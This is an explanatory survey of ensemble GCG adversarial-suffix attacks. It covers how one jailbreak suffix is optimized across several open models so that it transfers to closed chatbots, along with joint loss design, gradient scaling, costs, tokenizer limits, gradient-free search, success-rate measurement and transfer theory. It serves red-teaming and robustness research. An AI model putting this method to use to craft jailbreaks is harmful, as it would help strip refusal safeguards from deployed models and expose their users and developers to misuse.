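# Optimizing one adversarial suffix against several language models to make it transfer

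## Adversarial suffixes, source models and target models

An adversarial suffix is a string of text that an attacker adds to the end of a request, written in ordinary words, to make a language model answer when it would otherwise refuse. The suffix usually looks like gibberish. A search program finds it using a source model, which is a model whose internals the attacker can inspect. A target model is one not used in the search. If the suffix also works on a target model, researchers say it transfers.

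Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search method behind much of this research, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They ran it against several open models at once and reported that the resulting suffixes also worked on several commercial chatbots. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tried such suffixes on 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently. The two groups measured success differently, which is one reason to define terms carefully.

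### Tokens, refusals and access to the weights

A language model reads text as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A tokenizer splits the text into these tokens, and different model families use different tokenizers. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write an answer, the software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. Refusals are generated the same way, and appear when an apology is a more likely continuation than an answer.

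Developers make refusals likely through further training. Some train the model to imitate example answers, including refusals. Others also use human or AI judgements of which of two answers is better, through RLHF or DPO, and the result is called a preference-tuned model. Both approaches make harmful answers less likely but do not reliably remove the model's ability to write them, so an adversarial suffix may still elicit them.

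An attacker with the weights of an open model, the numbers that determine its behaviour, hardly needs a suffix to misuse it. A small amount of retraining can make its answers more harmful, as Meade and colleagues note from earlier work. A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and customers only exchange text with the model, so an outsider can neither retrain it nor compute the gradients that GCG relies on. Yet closed models are often more capable, and they are the ones most of the public uses. Transfer would let an attacker run the compute-intensive search on an open model and then use the finished suffix on a closed one.

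### The loss for one request and one model

GCG works by minimizing a loss, which should fall as the attack gets closer to working. Zou and colleagues based the loss on the improbability of an affirmative opening, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, because they found that a model that has begun to comply tends to go on complying. They rejected using the improbability of a particular harmful answer because a request has many possible answers, and each is specific to that request. The opening includes the restatement because a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" more likely, without helping the attacker.

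Write *x* for the whole prompt, suffix included, and *y* for the affirmative opening, with tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on. The probability of the opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The GCG loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

L(x) = −log p(y | x)

The loss is about 4.6 if the model gives the opening a probability of 1%, and about 0.1 if it gives 90%. The search may change only the suffix tokens inside *x*. The loss covers only the opening, so a low value does not guarantee a harmful answer. The model can still begin with "Sure" and then go off topic or refuse.

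Each step of the search swaps a single token. With a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, the size Llama 2 uses, there are 640,000 possible swaps, far too many to test one by one. GCG instead uses gradients from one backward pass through the model to estimate how each possible swap would change the loss. The estimate is a linear approximation of a nonlinear loss, so GCG uses it only to make a shortlist. In the 2023 experiments, the shortlist held the 256 most promising tokens for each position, or 5,120 swaps in all. The program drew 512 of these at random, ran the model forward on each resulting suffix to get its true loss, kept the best suffix, and repeated the process from there. Over 500 steps, this adds up to 256,000 evaluations.

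An older method, AutoPrompt, works almost identically to GCG but chooses one position before looking for a replacement. In a test where the attack had to make Llama-2-7B-Chat produce an exact harmful string, AutoPrompt succeeded on 3% of the strings and GCG on 57%, with both methods using the same number of candidates per step.

### Universality is not transfer

A universal suffix works on many different requests, including ones not used in the search. Zou and colleagues tested for this by optimizing one suffix on 25 requests and trying it on 100 new ones. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests for which the model gives a harmful answer. They reported an ASR on the new requests of 98% for Vicuna-7B and 84% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

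Both figures come from the model used in the search, so they are informative about universality but not about transfer to other models. Universality doesn't guarantee transfer. Meade and colleagues found suffixes that worked well for unfamiliar kinds of request on the model that produced them, but suffixes from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model failed on the 13-billion-parameter version.

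Published papers use these terms more loosely. In the title of Meade and colleagues' paper, "universal" refers to models, while in Zou and colleagues' experiments it refers mostly to requests. The abstract of *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* applies "transferable" to both prompts and models. A claim that suffixes "transfer" may therefore be based only on tests with new requests on the source model.

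### What "ensemble" can mean

The word "ensemble" causes worse trouble, because it covers three procedures that have little to do with one another.

In joint optimization, the attacker searches for one suffix that lowers the total loss across several source models. These models form the source set, which Meade and colleagues call an ensemble. In concatenation, the attacker joins several finished suffixes into one long suffix. The target then receives longer text, which does not always help. When Zou and colleagues joined three suffixes, GPT-4 more often failed to understand the input and asked for clarification.

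Under the any-of-several scoring rule, the experimenter tries several suffixes separately on each request and records a success if at least one works. Zou and colleagues called this rule "ensemble" and reported their highest success rates with it, such as 86.6% on GPT-3.5, compared with 47.4% for the single suffix optimized on the largest set of source models.

An invented example shows what the rule does. Suppose an experimenter has three suffixes and ten test requests.

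| Suffix | Requests on which it works | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 30% |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 30% |
| C | 5, 6, 7 | 30% |
| At least one of A, B, C | 1 to 7 | 70% |

No suffix in the table works on more than three requests, yet the any-of-several count in the bottom row is 70%. Adding a poor suffix, D, that works only on request 8 would lower the average ASR of the suffixes from 30% to 25% but raise the any-of-several count to 80%. Adding a suffix can never lower this count. How much the count rises depends on whether the suffixes succeed on different requests. If B and C had worked on exactly the same requests as A, the count would have stayed at 30%.

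Repeated tries with a single prompt have the same effect when the model picks its tokens partly at random. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in a published comparison. Huang and colleagues had reported success rates of 89% for their own attack and 31% for GCG on a Llama 2 model, but their attack could pick the best of 392 responses to each request, while GCG got one.

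Counting an attack as successful if any of several suffixes works is reasonable, because a real attacker can keep a list of suffixes and try them in turn. A company defending a chatbot should therefore care whether any of them gets through. But this count cannot show that adding source models made a suffix transfer better. To show that, the experimenter has to compare single suffixes with each other.

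### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Measuring an attack success rate (ASR) requires deciding whether each answer really complies with the request. Zou and colleagues counted a reasonable attempt at the request as a success and allowed for human judgement. Reading thousands of answers is slow, so most studies use software to judge them.

The crudest method of judging whether an attack succeeded is to look for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count every other response as a success. It is still used because it takes almost no computation and gives the same result every time. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 phrases as its primary measure on about 215,000 responses, with a language model as a second judge. But a response without a refusal phrase may still contain no useful information. *JailbreakBench*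 (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six automatic judges with the majority verdict of three human experts on 300 examples. Phrase matching agreed with the experts on 56% of the examples and counted as successes 64% of the answers they considered harmless.

Phrase matching can also fail completely on newer models. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, stopped using it on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that reasons in text before answering, because the stock apologies rarely appeared in that reasoning. On the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, where they could use both phrase matching and GPT-4o as a judge, the same attack scored 93.3% by phrase matching and 62.6% by GPT-4o.

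A classifier, a model trained to label answers as harmful or harmless, can err in the opposite direction by missing real successes. In the JailbreakBench comparison, the classifier Llama Guard raised few false alarms (9%) but missed 61% of the real successes. Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard, so their transfer figures may well be too low. But this can hardly be the only reason for their zeros, because a classifier that catches about two in five successes should still detect some when a suffix works often.

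General-purpose language models with written grading instructions come closest to human verdicts. Llama-3-70B agreed with the experts on 90.7% of the JailbreakBench examples, while the experts agreed with one another on about 95%. The choice of model seems to matter as much as the instructions. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran the JailbreakBench instructions on a different model, which was one of the weaker of the six judges tested. On a set of 330 answers with no outright refusals, about a third of the answers it marked as successful jailbreaks were unsuccessful according to the human labels. The best judge in that study, JADES, breaks each request into smaller questions and grades the answer to each. It matched 92.3% of the human labels on a second set of 400 answers, although the team that designed JADES also built that set.

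Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how such errors feed into a reported rate. If the true success rate is α, the judge will on average report

(share of real successes it catches) × α + (share of failures it passes) × (1 − α).

With the error rates from JailbreakBench, a true attack success rate of 50% would be measured as roughly 78% by phrase matching and 24% by Llama Guard. These numbers are only illustrative, because error rates vary with the kind of answer. This variation can also distort transfer studies, which compare different target models. A judge may misclassify one model's style of refusal as compliance, making that model look easier to break than one whose refusals are recognised. Chouldechova and colleagues also suspect that gibberish suffixes produce more confused, made-up answers than other attacks do, and that judges wrongly count some of these as successes.

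### Subtracting what the model does anyway

Some models answer harmful requests without any suffix. When Meade and colleagues tested models on requests from Zou and colleagues' AdvBench benchmark without a suffix, 32% of Koala-7B's answers were harmful, compared with 8% for Vicuna-7B and none for Llama2-7B-Chat. An ASR of 40% would therefore be 8 percentage points above the baseline on Koala but 40 points above it on Llama 2. Sometimes the test requests themselves are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one set of supposedly forbidden requests included questions as innocent as asking for tips on using dating apps.

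Meade and colleagues report ΔASR, the attack success rate (ASR) with the suffix minus the rate without it. This subtraction can change which model looks weaker. Nguyen and colleagues ran GCG on 50 requests and scored the answers with phrase matching, a classifier and a language model.

| Model and judge | With suffix | Without suffix | ΔASR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, phrase matching | 90% | 30% | 60 |
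| Vicuna-7B, classifier | 36% | 4% | 32 |
| Vicuna-7B, language model | 34% | 24% | 10 |
| Llama 2-7B, phrase matching | 34% | 0% | 34 |
| Llama 2-7B, classifier | 4% | 0% | 4 |
| Llama 2-7B, language model | 18% | 0% | 18 |

According to the language-model judge, Vicuna has the higher ASR and Llama 2 the higher ΔASR. With 50 requests, the gap between 10 and 18 points is only four requests, which is too small to support much of a conclusion about the two models. It does show that accounting for the baseline can change which model ranks higher.

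ΔASR cannot exceed 68 points for a model that already complies with 32% of requests. Meade and colleagues set negative values to zero, which hides any case where a suffix made the model refuse more often and slightly raises the averages.

The baseline should also get as many tries as the attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of their 50 requests 100 times to Llama 2-7B without a suffix. With one try per request, the language-model judge had found no successes, but with 100 tries it found at least one for half of the requests.

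## How one suffix is optimized against several models and many requests

A suffix found with one request and one model may depend on quirks of either. To find suffixes that would work more widely, Zou and colleagues still used the GCG search, but to lower the sum of the losses over multiple requests and source models.

### The joint objective

Write *s* for the suffix, rⱼ for request number *j*, and yⱼ for the affirmative opening that goes with that request. Each source model *m* receives the request and the suffix inside its own chat format, the fixed text that marks where the user's turn starts and ends. The loss for one pair of model and request is

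Lₘⱼ(s) = −log pₘ(yⱼ | rⱼ, s)

and the joint objective adds up these losses:

L(s) = Σₘ Σⱼ Lₘⱼ(s)

With four source models and 25 requests, the sum has 100 terms. Every term contains the same suffix, which is the only thing the search may change. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) gives each term in the objective an optional weight. With every weight set to 1, this is the plain sum.

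The sum of the negative logarithms of several probabilities is the negative logarithm of their product. Lowering the total therefore raises the probability that every source model gives the affirmative opening on every request, assuming the models answer independently. The sum already favours progress on pairs of model and request where the opening is unlikely. Raising the probability of an opening from 1% to 2% lowers the total by 0.69, while raising it from 90% to 99% lowers it by only 0.10.

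As written, the sum also gives more weight to requests with long openings, because every token of the opening adds to the loss. If a model gives each token a probability of 90%, an opening of 10 tokens has a loss of 1.05 and one of 20 tokens has a loss of 2.11. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) reports that attacks of this kind typically average the loss over the tokens, which removes the effect.

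Researchers still use the scheme, both for jailbreaks and for other purposes. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) sums losses and gradients over a set of prompts in the same way to find a suffix that steers a model's answers to all of them.

### Choosing one swap for every pair

Each step now needs a backward pass for every pair of model and request. Each pass produces a table of estimates with one row per suffix position and one column per vocabulary token.

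The program adds these tables together, entry by entry, to find the swaps that look good overall. Before adding them, it scales each gradient to unit norm, dividing its numbers by a common factor so that their squares add up to 1. Zou and colleagues mention this in one sentence and give no reason. The likely reason is that some pairs have much larger gradients than others, and the largest would mostly determine a plain sum. Here is an invented example with only two possible swaps, where a negative number predicts a fall in the loss.

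| | Swap P | Swap Q |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | −6 | −8 |
| Second pair | −1 | 0 |
| Sum without scaling | −7 | −8 |
| First pair, scaled | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Second pair, scaled | −1 | 0 |
| Sum with scaling | −1.6 | −0.8 |

Scaling moves swap P, which helps both pairs, ahead of swap Q, which does nothing for the second pair. Scaling matters only because several gradients are added together. As Ciosek and colleagues note, multiplying all the numbers for one position by the same positive factor does not change the ranking of its tokens.

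Scaling also discards information, so a pair on which the suffix already works, with little left to gain, can count as much as a pair on which it still fails. It also doesn't help when the best swaps for two models conflict, a problem that also occurs in attacks on image classifiers that use large sets of source models.

The program makes a single shortlist from the summed table because there is only one suffix, so any swap changes the prompt for every model and request. It then tests 512 candidates, as in the basic method, but on every pair of model and request, and keeps the one with the lowest total loss.

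GCG uses gradients only to shortlist candidate token substitutions, so the gradients can be approximate. Ciosek and colleagues' variant of GCG therefore skips the backward pass and predicts the gradient from the model's internal activations.

The best of the 512 candidates replaces the current suffix even if its total loss is higher, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. Zou et al. and Meade et al. therefore took the suffix with the lowest loss in the run, which may not be the last one.

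### Adding requests in stages

The search starts with the first of the 25 requests and adds the next one each time the suffix succeeds on all the requests included so far. Earlier requests stay in the summed loss, so if a swap lowers the loss on a new request but raises it on an old one, the increase offsets at least part of the decrease.

Zou and colleagues found that this worked better than optimizing for all requests from the start, but they give no figures or explanation. One plausible explanation is that the search starts from an arbitrary suffix that works on no request. The gradients for 25 requests may then point to many different swaps, and their sum may not point to any swap that makes even one request succeed. A suffix that already works on one request probably contains something that helps with others, so the search can continue from a better starting point.

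Under the staging rule, the program adds a request only when the suffix succeeds on all the current ones, so a single request on which the suffix never succeeds can keep the later ones out of the search. A run with a list of 25 requests may therefore have used fewer, and the order of the list can affect the result. Zou and colleagues describe staging for requests but not for source models.

Optimizing on many requests is the usual way to get a universal suffix, but not the only way. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) tested a version of GCG that optimizes on one request at a time and adds a loss term that rewards suffixes for capturing more of the model's attention. With a budget of ten requests, this version consistently produced more than one suffix that beat the suffix from the multi-request search. The comparison somewhat favors the single-request version,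 because its ten separate searches give ten suffixes while the joint search gives one. Still, the result suggests that some suffixes become universal without being optimized on other requests.

### What the search costs

Measuring the true losses takes up most of the computation. The largest source set in the 2023 experiments had four models, with 25 requests. If all the requests are in play, one step requires

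512 candidates × 25 requests × 4 models = 51,200 evaluations

and 500 steps require 25.6 million, a hundred times as many as for one request and one model. The gradients add just 100 backward passes per step.

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a GCG step with 512 candidates, one request and one model, Llama 3, took about 1.3 seconds on an H100, a processor common in AI data centres. At that speed, 500 steps take about 11 minutes. With 100 pairs of request and model instead of one, each step would take 130 seconds and the whole search about 18 hours. This estimate is crude because it assumes that a single processor does all the work and that every source model runs as fast as Llama 3. Still, it is consistent with the 24-hour limit that Meade and colleagues set for their own runs.

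*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), which uses a different gradient method, could not fit the gradients for all the requests in memory at once, so it computed them in batches and accumulated the results.

Adding requests in stages reduces the number of evaluations. If a new request were added every 20 steps, each step would use an average of 13 requests and the total would fall to about 13.3 million, although the program would also have to check whether the suffix succeeds on the current requests.

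### Why the source models had to share a tokenizer

Adding two gradients makes sense only if each entry refers to the same swap in both. Models with the same tokenizer meet this condition even when they differ in size, because a given column of the gradient stands for the same piece of text in each. Zou and colleagues point out that this would not hold for an attack on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, because each model has its own.

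When models use different tokenizers, the columns no longer match. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, while the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen-7B has 151,643. Nurlanov and colleagues calculate that 60% of Llama 2's tokens also exist in Qwen's vocabulary, but only 11% of Qwen's exist in Llama 2's. The number of rows can also differ, because two tokenizers may split the same text into different numbers of tokens. They also report that suffixes from searches on single models averaged about 20 tokens under Llama 2's tokenizer, 22 under Qwen's and 27 under that of Baichuan2, another Chinese model.

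Mismatched rows can be a problem even with a single model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to use GCG against SmoothLLM, a defence that runs the model on several copies of a prompt, each with random character changes. These changes altered the number of tokens. Within several steps, the gradients for the copies had different dimensions, so the program could not add them.

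The first sets of source models therefore each came from one family. Zou and colleagues used two sizes of Vicuna and, in one run, added two sizes of Guanaco. All four models descend from Meta's LLaMA models and use the same tokenizer. Meade and colleagues had six preference-tuned models but could not combine Gemma or Starling models with Llama 2, so they used three pairs, each from one family. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) calls a shared tokenizer a prerequisite for attacking several models and again uses Vicuna and its variants.

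The early experiments provide limited evidence about the effect of adding source models, because the four models in the largest set share an architecture, a tokenizer and much of their training. A suffix that works on all four may still exploit something peculiar to that family. If it fails on an unrelated model, the reason could be that joint optimization does little for transfer or just that the source models were too similar.

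Models need a shared tokenizer only when their gradients are summed. The finished suffix is plain text, so any language model can process it. *InjecMEM* (2026), a paper on attacks against the memory of AI agents, describes an approximate way around the shared-tokenizer requirement by carrying gradients from one vocabulary to another.

### Searching without gradients

Nurlanov and colleagues avoid the problem by giving up gradients altogether. Their method, RAILS (short for random iterative local search), makes random token swaps in the current suffix to produce 1,024 candidates per step. Each candidate goes to every source model as text, and each model's own tokenizer splits it. The program then adds up the losses with a weight *w* for each model:

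L(s) = Σₘ wₘ · Lₘ(s, split by the tokenizer of model *m*)

The candidate with the lowest weighted total becomes the new suffix. During the search, RAILS shifts weight towards the models that the suffix has not yet broken. The paper does not give a formula for the shift.

RAILS also uses a stricter loss than GCG. GCG can lower its loss by making the later words of "Sure, here is" more likely, even if the model would never start with "Sure". RAILS adds a large penalty as soon as the model's most probable token differs from the target opening, so the search must get the first tokens right before it can gain much from the later ones.

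Nurlanov and colleagues compared GCG with a bare version of RAILS, which uses random swaps instead of gradients, on Llama 2 7B. Both methods had the same suffix length and a budget of 250,000 evaluations. RAILS reached an ASR of 42% and GCG 45%, with reported margins of 4 and 5 points. On this model at least, gradients helped little at equal budgets. The test used one source model at a time, so it does not show how well random swaps work when a suffix has to succeed against several.

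RAILS optimizes each suffix against several models but for only one request, so nothing in the method pushes a suffix to be universal, although the paper's conclusion uses the word. With three source models and the 600 to 1,000 steps that Nurlanov and colleagues used, one search takes 1.8 to 3.1 million evaluations. Separate searches for 25 requests would take 46 to 77 million if each ran to the end, compared with 25.6 million for one universal GCG suffix. The method's advantage is freedom in choosing source models, which its designers credit for better transfer to closed models.

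### A low total can hide a failure

RAILS uses changing weights because a plain sum can favour a suffix that works very well on one model and badly on another. Suppose the search has to choose between two candidate suffixes, A and B.

| Candidate | Loss on model 1 | Loss on model 2 | Plain sum | Worst loss | Weights 0.25 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.525 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

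A wins under the plain sum. B wins if only the worst loss counts, and also under a weighted sum with 0.25 on model 1 and 0.75 on model 2. If the two weights add up to 1, B wins whenever model 2's weight is above about 0.58.

Candidate A gets the affirmative opening from model 1 about 90% of the time and from model 2 about 14% of the time. Candidate B gets it about 30% of the time from each. The chance of getting it from both models is 12% for A and 9% for B, which is why A scores better on the plain sum. A probably breaks model 1, whereas B may break neither model, since a refusal could still be more likely than an opening with a probability of 30%. The reason to choose B anyway is that a search that keeps choosing candidates like A may never make progress on model 2.

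The idea of weighting models by difficulty comes from work on images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, looked for a single alteration to an image that would fool several classifiers. They minimized the worst loss instead of the average. Taken literally, this puts all the weight on whichever model is currently hardest, and the weight can jump from model to model as the search proceeds, which makes it unstable. They therefore added a penalty for uneven weights. In the notation used here, with *K* source models, the search looks for the *s* that minimizes

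max over w of [ Σₘ wₘ Lₘ(s) − (γ/2) Σₘ (wₘ − 1/K)² ]

where the weights are at least zero and add up to 1. If γ is close to zero, only the worst loss counts. If γ is very large, all weights are equal and the objective becomes the plain average. The program alternates between changing the image and adjusting the weights, and the weights at the end indicate how hard each model was to fool. The same formula works for requests: replace the models with a list of inputs, and the weights show which inputs are hardest.

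On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, this method beat plain averaging by an average of 9% to 35% across three kinds of task. *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (2019) then combined learned weights with a search that needs no gradients, as RAILS would later do for text, and achieved a lower loss than averaging on the hardest combination of model and image class. Both results concern the models used in the search, so they are not direct evidence about transfer.

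A suffix that has to work on several models has less freedom to suit any one of them, however the models are weighted. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) measured this compromise with images meant to make AI agents choose a particular item in a web shop. An image optimized jointly for three models did worse on each than images optimized for that model alone. The drop was about 5 to 7 percentage points on Qwen3-VL but more than 20 on Kimi-VL.

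With text, a joint search can fail even on the models it optimizes against. Meade and colleagues ran three searches on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models together, and two of the three resulting suffixes drew no harmful answers from either model. Such a suffix will almost certainly fail on other models too, but that failure is weak evidence about transfer, because the suffix didn't work on the original models either.

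## Theory: why more source models should help on an unseen one

Joint optimization rewards a suffix only for working on the source models. The usual reason to expect it to also work on a target model is an analogy with machine learning. A classifier trained on ten photographs can memorize them, but one trained on ten thousand has to rely on features that also appear in new photographs. Likewise, a suffix optimized against one model can exploit a quirk of that model, while a suffix that works on many models is more likely to exploit something that other models share.

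| Training a classifier | Optimizing a suffix |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Tokens of the suffix |
| Training examples | Source models |
| A new example | The target model |
| Overfitting | Exploiting quirks of the source models |

*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the analogy to a 2018 paper by Dong and colleagues on attacks against image classifiers. Most of the mathematics also comes from work on images, where the attacker changes pixel values slightly instead of choosing tokens, and only part of it carries over to suffixes.

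### How fast the attack approaches the best one

The analogy needs a population from which both the source models and the target come, just as training and test photographs come from one collection. Suppose such a population exists, and let Lₘ(s) be the loss of suffix *s* on model *m*, added up over the requests. With *K* source models, define

source loss: L̂(s) = (1/K) Σₘ Lₘ(s)

population loss: L(s) = the average of Lₘ(s) over all models in the population

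The attacker can compute only the source loss, but the population loss measures how well the suffix does on average on a model outside the source set. Let ŝ be the suffix with the lowest source loss and s* the suffix with the lowest population loss. The excess loss, L(ŝ) − L(s*), is how much higher the population loss is because the attacker searched on only *K* models.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, worked out how attacks on images improve with the number of source models, *K*. The distance between the attack found and the best attack shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, and the excess loss in proportion to 1/K. Four times as many source models would halve the distance and cut the excess loss to a quarter.

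The proof uses the slope of the loss at the best attack. Each model has its own slope there, but the slopes average to zero over the whole population because the best attack is a minimum of the population loss. Over *K* randomly drawn models, the average slope is typically of size 1/√K, by the central limit theorem, and it moves the minimum by a proportional distance. Near a smooth minimum, the population loss rises with the square of the distance from it, so the excess loss is proportional to (1/√K)², or 1/K.

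This argument requires the models to be drawn independently from one population. Liu and colleagues concede that their experiments don't meet this condition, because their source and target classifiers are all public models pretrained on the same photo collection, ImageNet. They therefore call their theorems "a sign of convergence" and do not use them to predict their measurements. In those measurements, the success rate rose with the logarithm of the number of source models.

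The proof also assumes that the slope is zero at the minimum. That need not hold for images, because an attacker may change each pixel only up to a small fixed limit, and the best attack may lie at that limit. Suffixes fit the proof even less well. Tokens are discrete, so the loss does not vary smoothly with the suffix and its minimum can't shift by a small amount. The proof therefore does not establish the 1/√K and 1/K rates for suffixes. Its underlying idea does not depend on smoothness, however, since averaging over more models still brings the source loss closer to the population loss.

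Even for images, no experiment comes close to using enough source models for these rates to apply. For the negative log-probability loss, which GCG also uses, Liu and colleagues put the excess loss at about *D*/(2*K*), where *D* is the number of values in the input and *K* is the number of source models. Their colour images of 224 by 224 pixels have 150,528 values each. With 64 source models, their largest set, the formula gives an excess loss of 1,176, while the losses they measured range from 0 to about 10. An excess loss of 1 would require about 75,000 source models.

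### A bound that allows for dependent models

Yao and colleagues drop the assumption of independent draws and derive an upper bound on the excess loss, which they call the transferability error. Their attacker tries to raise the loss on the correct label, while the GCG attacker tries to lower the loss on an affirmative opening, but the same argument applies to both.

They begin by showing that the transferability error is at most twice the largest gap between source loss and population loss. Suppose that this gap is never more than *g* for any attack the rules allow. The best attack, s*, then has a source loss of at most L(s*) + g. The attack that the search found, ŝ, has the lowest source loss of all, so its source loss is no higher than that. Its population loss can exceed its source loss by at most another *g*, which gives

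L(ŝ) ≤ L(s*) + 2g

The rest of the proof limits the gap. With probability at least 1 − δ,

transferability error ≤ 4R + √[ (18γβ²/K) · ln( 2^(2+1/γ) · H^(1/α) / δ ) ]

Here β is the largest possible loss on one model, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. The number α can be anything above 1, and γ equals α/(α − 1), so γ is 2 when α is 2.

*R* measures how flexibly an attack can fit the source models. Suppose we toss a coin for each source model, then look for a single attack with a high loss on the "heads" models and a low loss on the "tails" models. If the rules allow such an attack for almost any pattern of heads and tails, *R* is large. A good result on the source models is then weak evidence about other models, because the search could have fitted almost any pattern.

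*H*, the Hellinger integral, measures dependence among the source models. It compares the probability of drawing these models together with the probability of drawing the same models independently. It equals 1 for independent models and grows as they become more dependent.

Yao and colleagues draw three pieces of advice from the formula. More source models help because *K* divides the second term. For a simple type of neural network, Yao and colleagues show that the limit on *R* also falls as 1/√K. Source models that depend less on one another help by lowering *H*. Source models with smaller weights help if the attack is overfitting, because they lower the limit on *R*.

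With four source models, the bound gives no information. Even in the most favourable case, with independent source models and α = 2, its second term alone is 6.5β at a 5% risk of error, while the transferability error can never exceed β because every loss lies between 0 and β. The second term drops below β only with at least 171 source models. Yao and colleagues used at most 18 in one attack, so their experiments can support the advice but cannot test the bound.

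Dependence among the source models weakens the bound further. In one worked case, Yao and colleagues assume that only a core group of the source models really matters for transfer. If the core grows more slowly than the source set, the second term still shrinks to zero. But if the core is always, say, a third of the source set, the limit they derive for that term stays above zero no matter how many models the attacker adds. Transfer may still improve in that case, but the bound no longer guarantees it.

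The bound also assumes that the target comes from the same population as the source models, which Yao and colleagues suggest could be all models with a low error rate on their task. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), another paper on images, instead allows the target to come from an unknown domain that may differ from the source domain. Its bound includes the largest difference between the source and target losses in the neighbourhood of the attack. Adding source models of the same kind does not reduce that difference. Optimizing a suffix on models descended from LLaMA and testing it on a company's closed chatbot is closer to this second case than to drawing all the models at random from one population.

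### Whether disagreement between models helps

The advice to use diverse source models has a second basis in the same paper. For a squared-error loss, Yao and colleagues split the population loss of an attack exactly into two parts:

population loss = loss of the average prediction + variance of the predictions

Since their attacker wants a high loss, they read this as a reason to choose source models that are easy to fool and different from one another. The formula does not fully support that reading, because the variance is over the whole population, which the attacker does not choose by picking source models. A higher average loss also does not always mean that the attack fools more models. The following invented example has two classifiers whose correct output is +1, and any negative output counts as a mistake.

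| | Output of classifier 1 | Output of classifier 2 | Loss of the average | Variance | Average loss | Classifiers fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 2 |
| Attack B | +1 | −2 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 1 |

Attack B's average loss is twice attack A's, entirely because of the variance, but B fools only one classifier. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, though, the variance was only about a tenth of the loss, so it mattered little.

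Researchers disagree about whether the source models should be varied. Some attack methods make them more varied, while others reduce the differences between their gradients. The two approaches may be solving different problems. Varied models make it harder for the search to succeed by exploiting one quirk, but their gradients can conflict and stall the search. Liu and colleagues saw the summed gradient of many image classifiers shrink almost to zero under a standard method. The theorems don't address this problem because they assume that the search finds the attack with the lowest source loss. GCG often doesn't, as the failed searches on two Llama 2 models showed.

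### Similar source models count for less

A standard formula from statistics gives a feel for how much dependence can matter. Take one fixed suffix and suppose that its loss varies across the population with variance σ². If the losses on any two source models have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average over *K* models is

σ² (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

The variance of the source loss is the sum of the *K* variances, each σ², and the K(K − 1) covariances, each ρσ², all divided by K². A smaller variance means that the source loss is a better estimate of the population loss. The correlations in this illustration are invented.

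| Source models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² |
| 4 | 0.25σ² | 0.40σ² | 0.85σ² |
| 16 | 0.06σ² | 0.25σ² | 0.81σ² |
| 64 | 0.02σ² | 0.21σ² | 0.80σ² |
| No limit | 0 | 0.20σ² | 0.80σ² |

Four models with a correlation of 0.8 reduce the variance by only 15%, about as much as 1.2 independent models would. Adding 60 more reduces it little further, because the variance cannot fall below ρσ². At a correlation of 0.2, four models reduce the variance as much as 2.5 independent ones would.

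If the attacker picks a model family at random and takes all the source models from it, the floor comes from differences between families, and the correlation ρ is the share of the variance due to them. Adding more models from that family gives a better estimate of how the suffix does on it, but not of how it does on other families. The largest source set in the 2023 GCG experiments was roughly like this, with four related models. Two sources from unrelated families could help more than all four, if the search can optimize one suffix against both.

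### Four models and 10⁹⁰ suffixes

The variance formula applies to a suffix chosen before anyone looks at the source models. A search instead picks the suffix that happens to do best on them, so its source loss tends to understate its loss on an unseen model. Learning theory has a standard correction, the union bound, which suits suffixes because there are only finitely many of them. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applied it to prompts that turn a vision-language model into an image classifier. In suffix transfer, the source models take the place of the training images.

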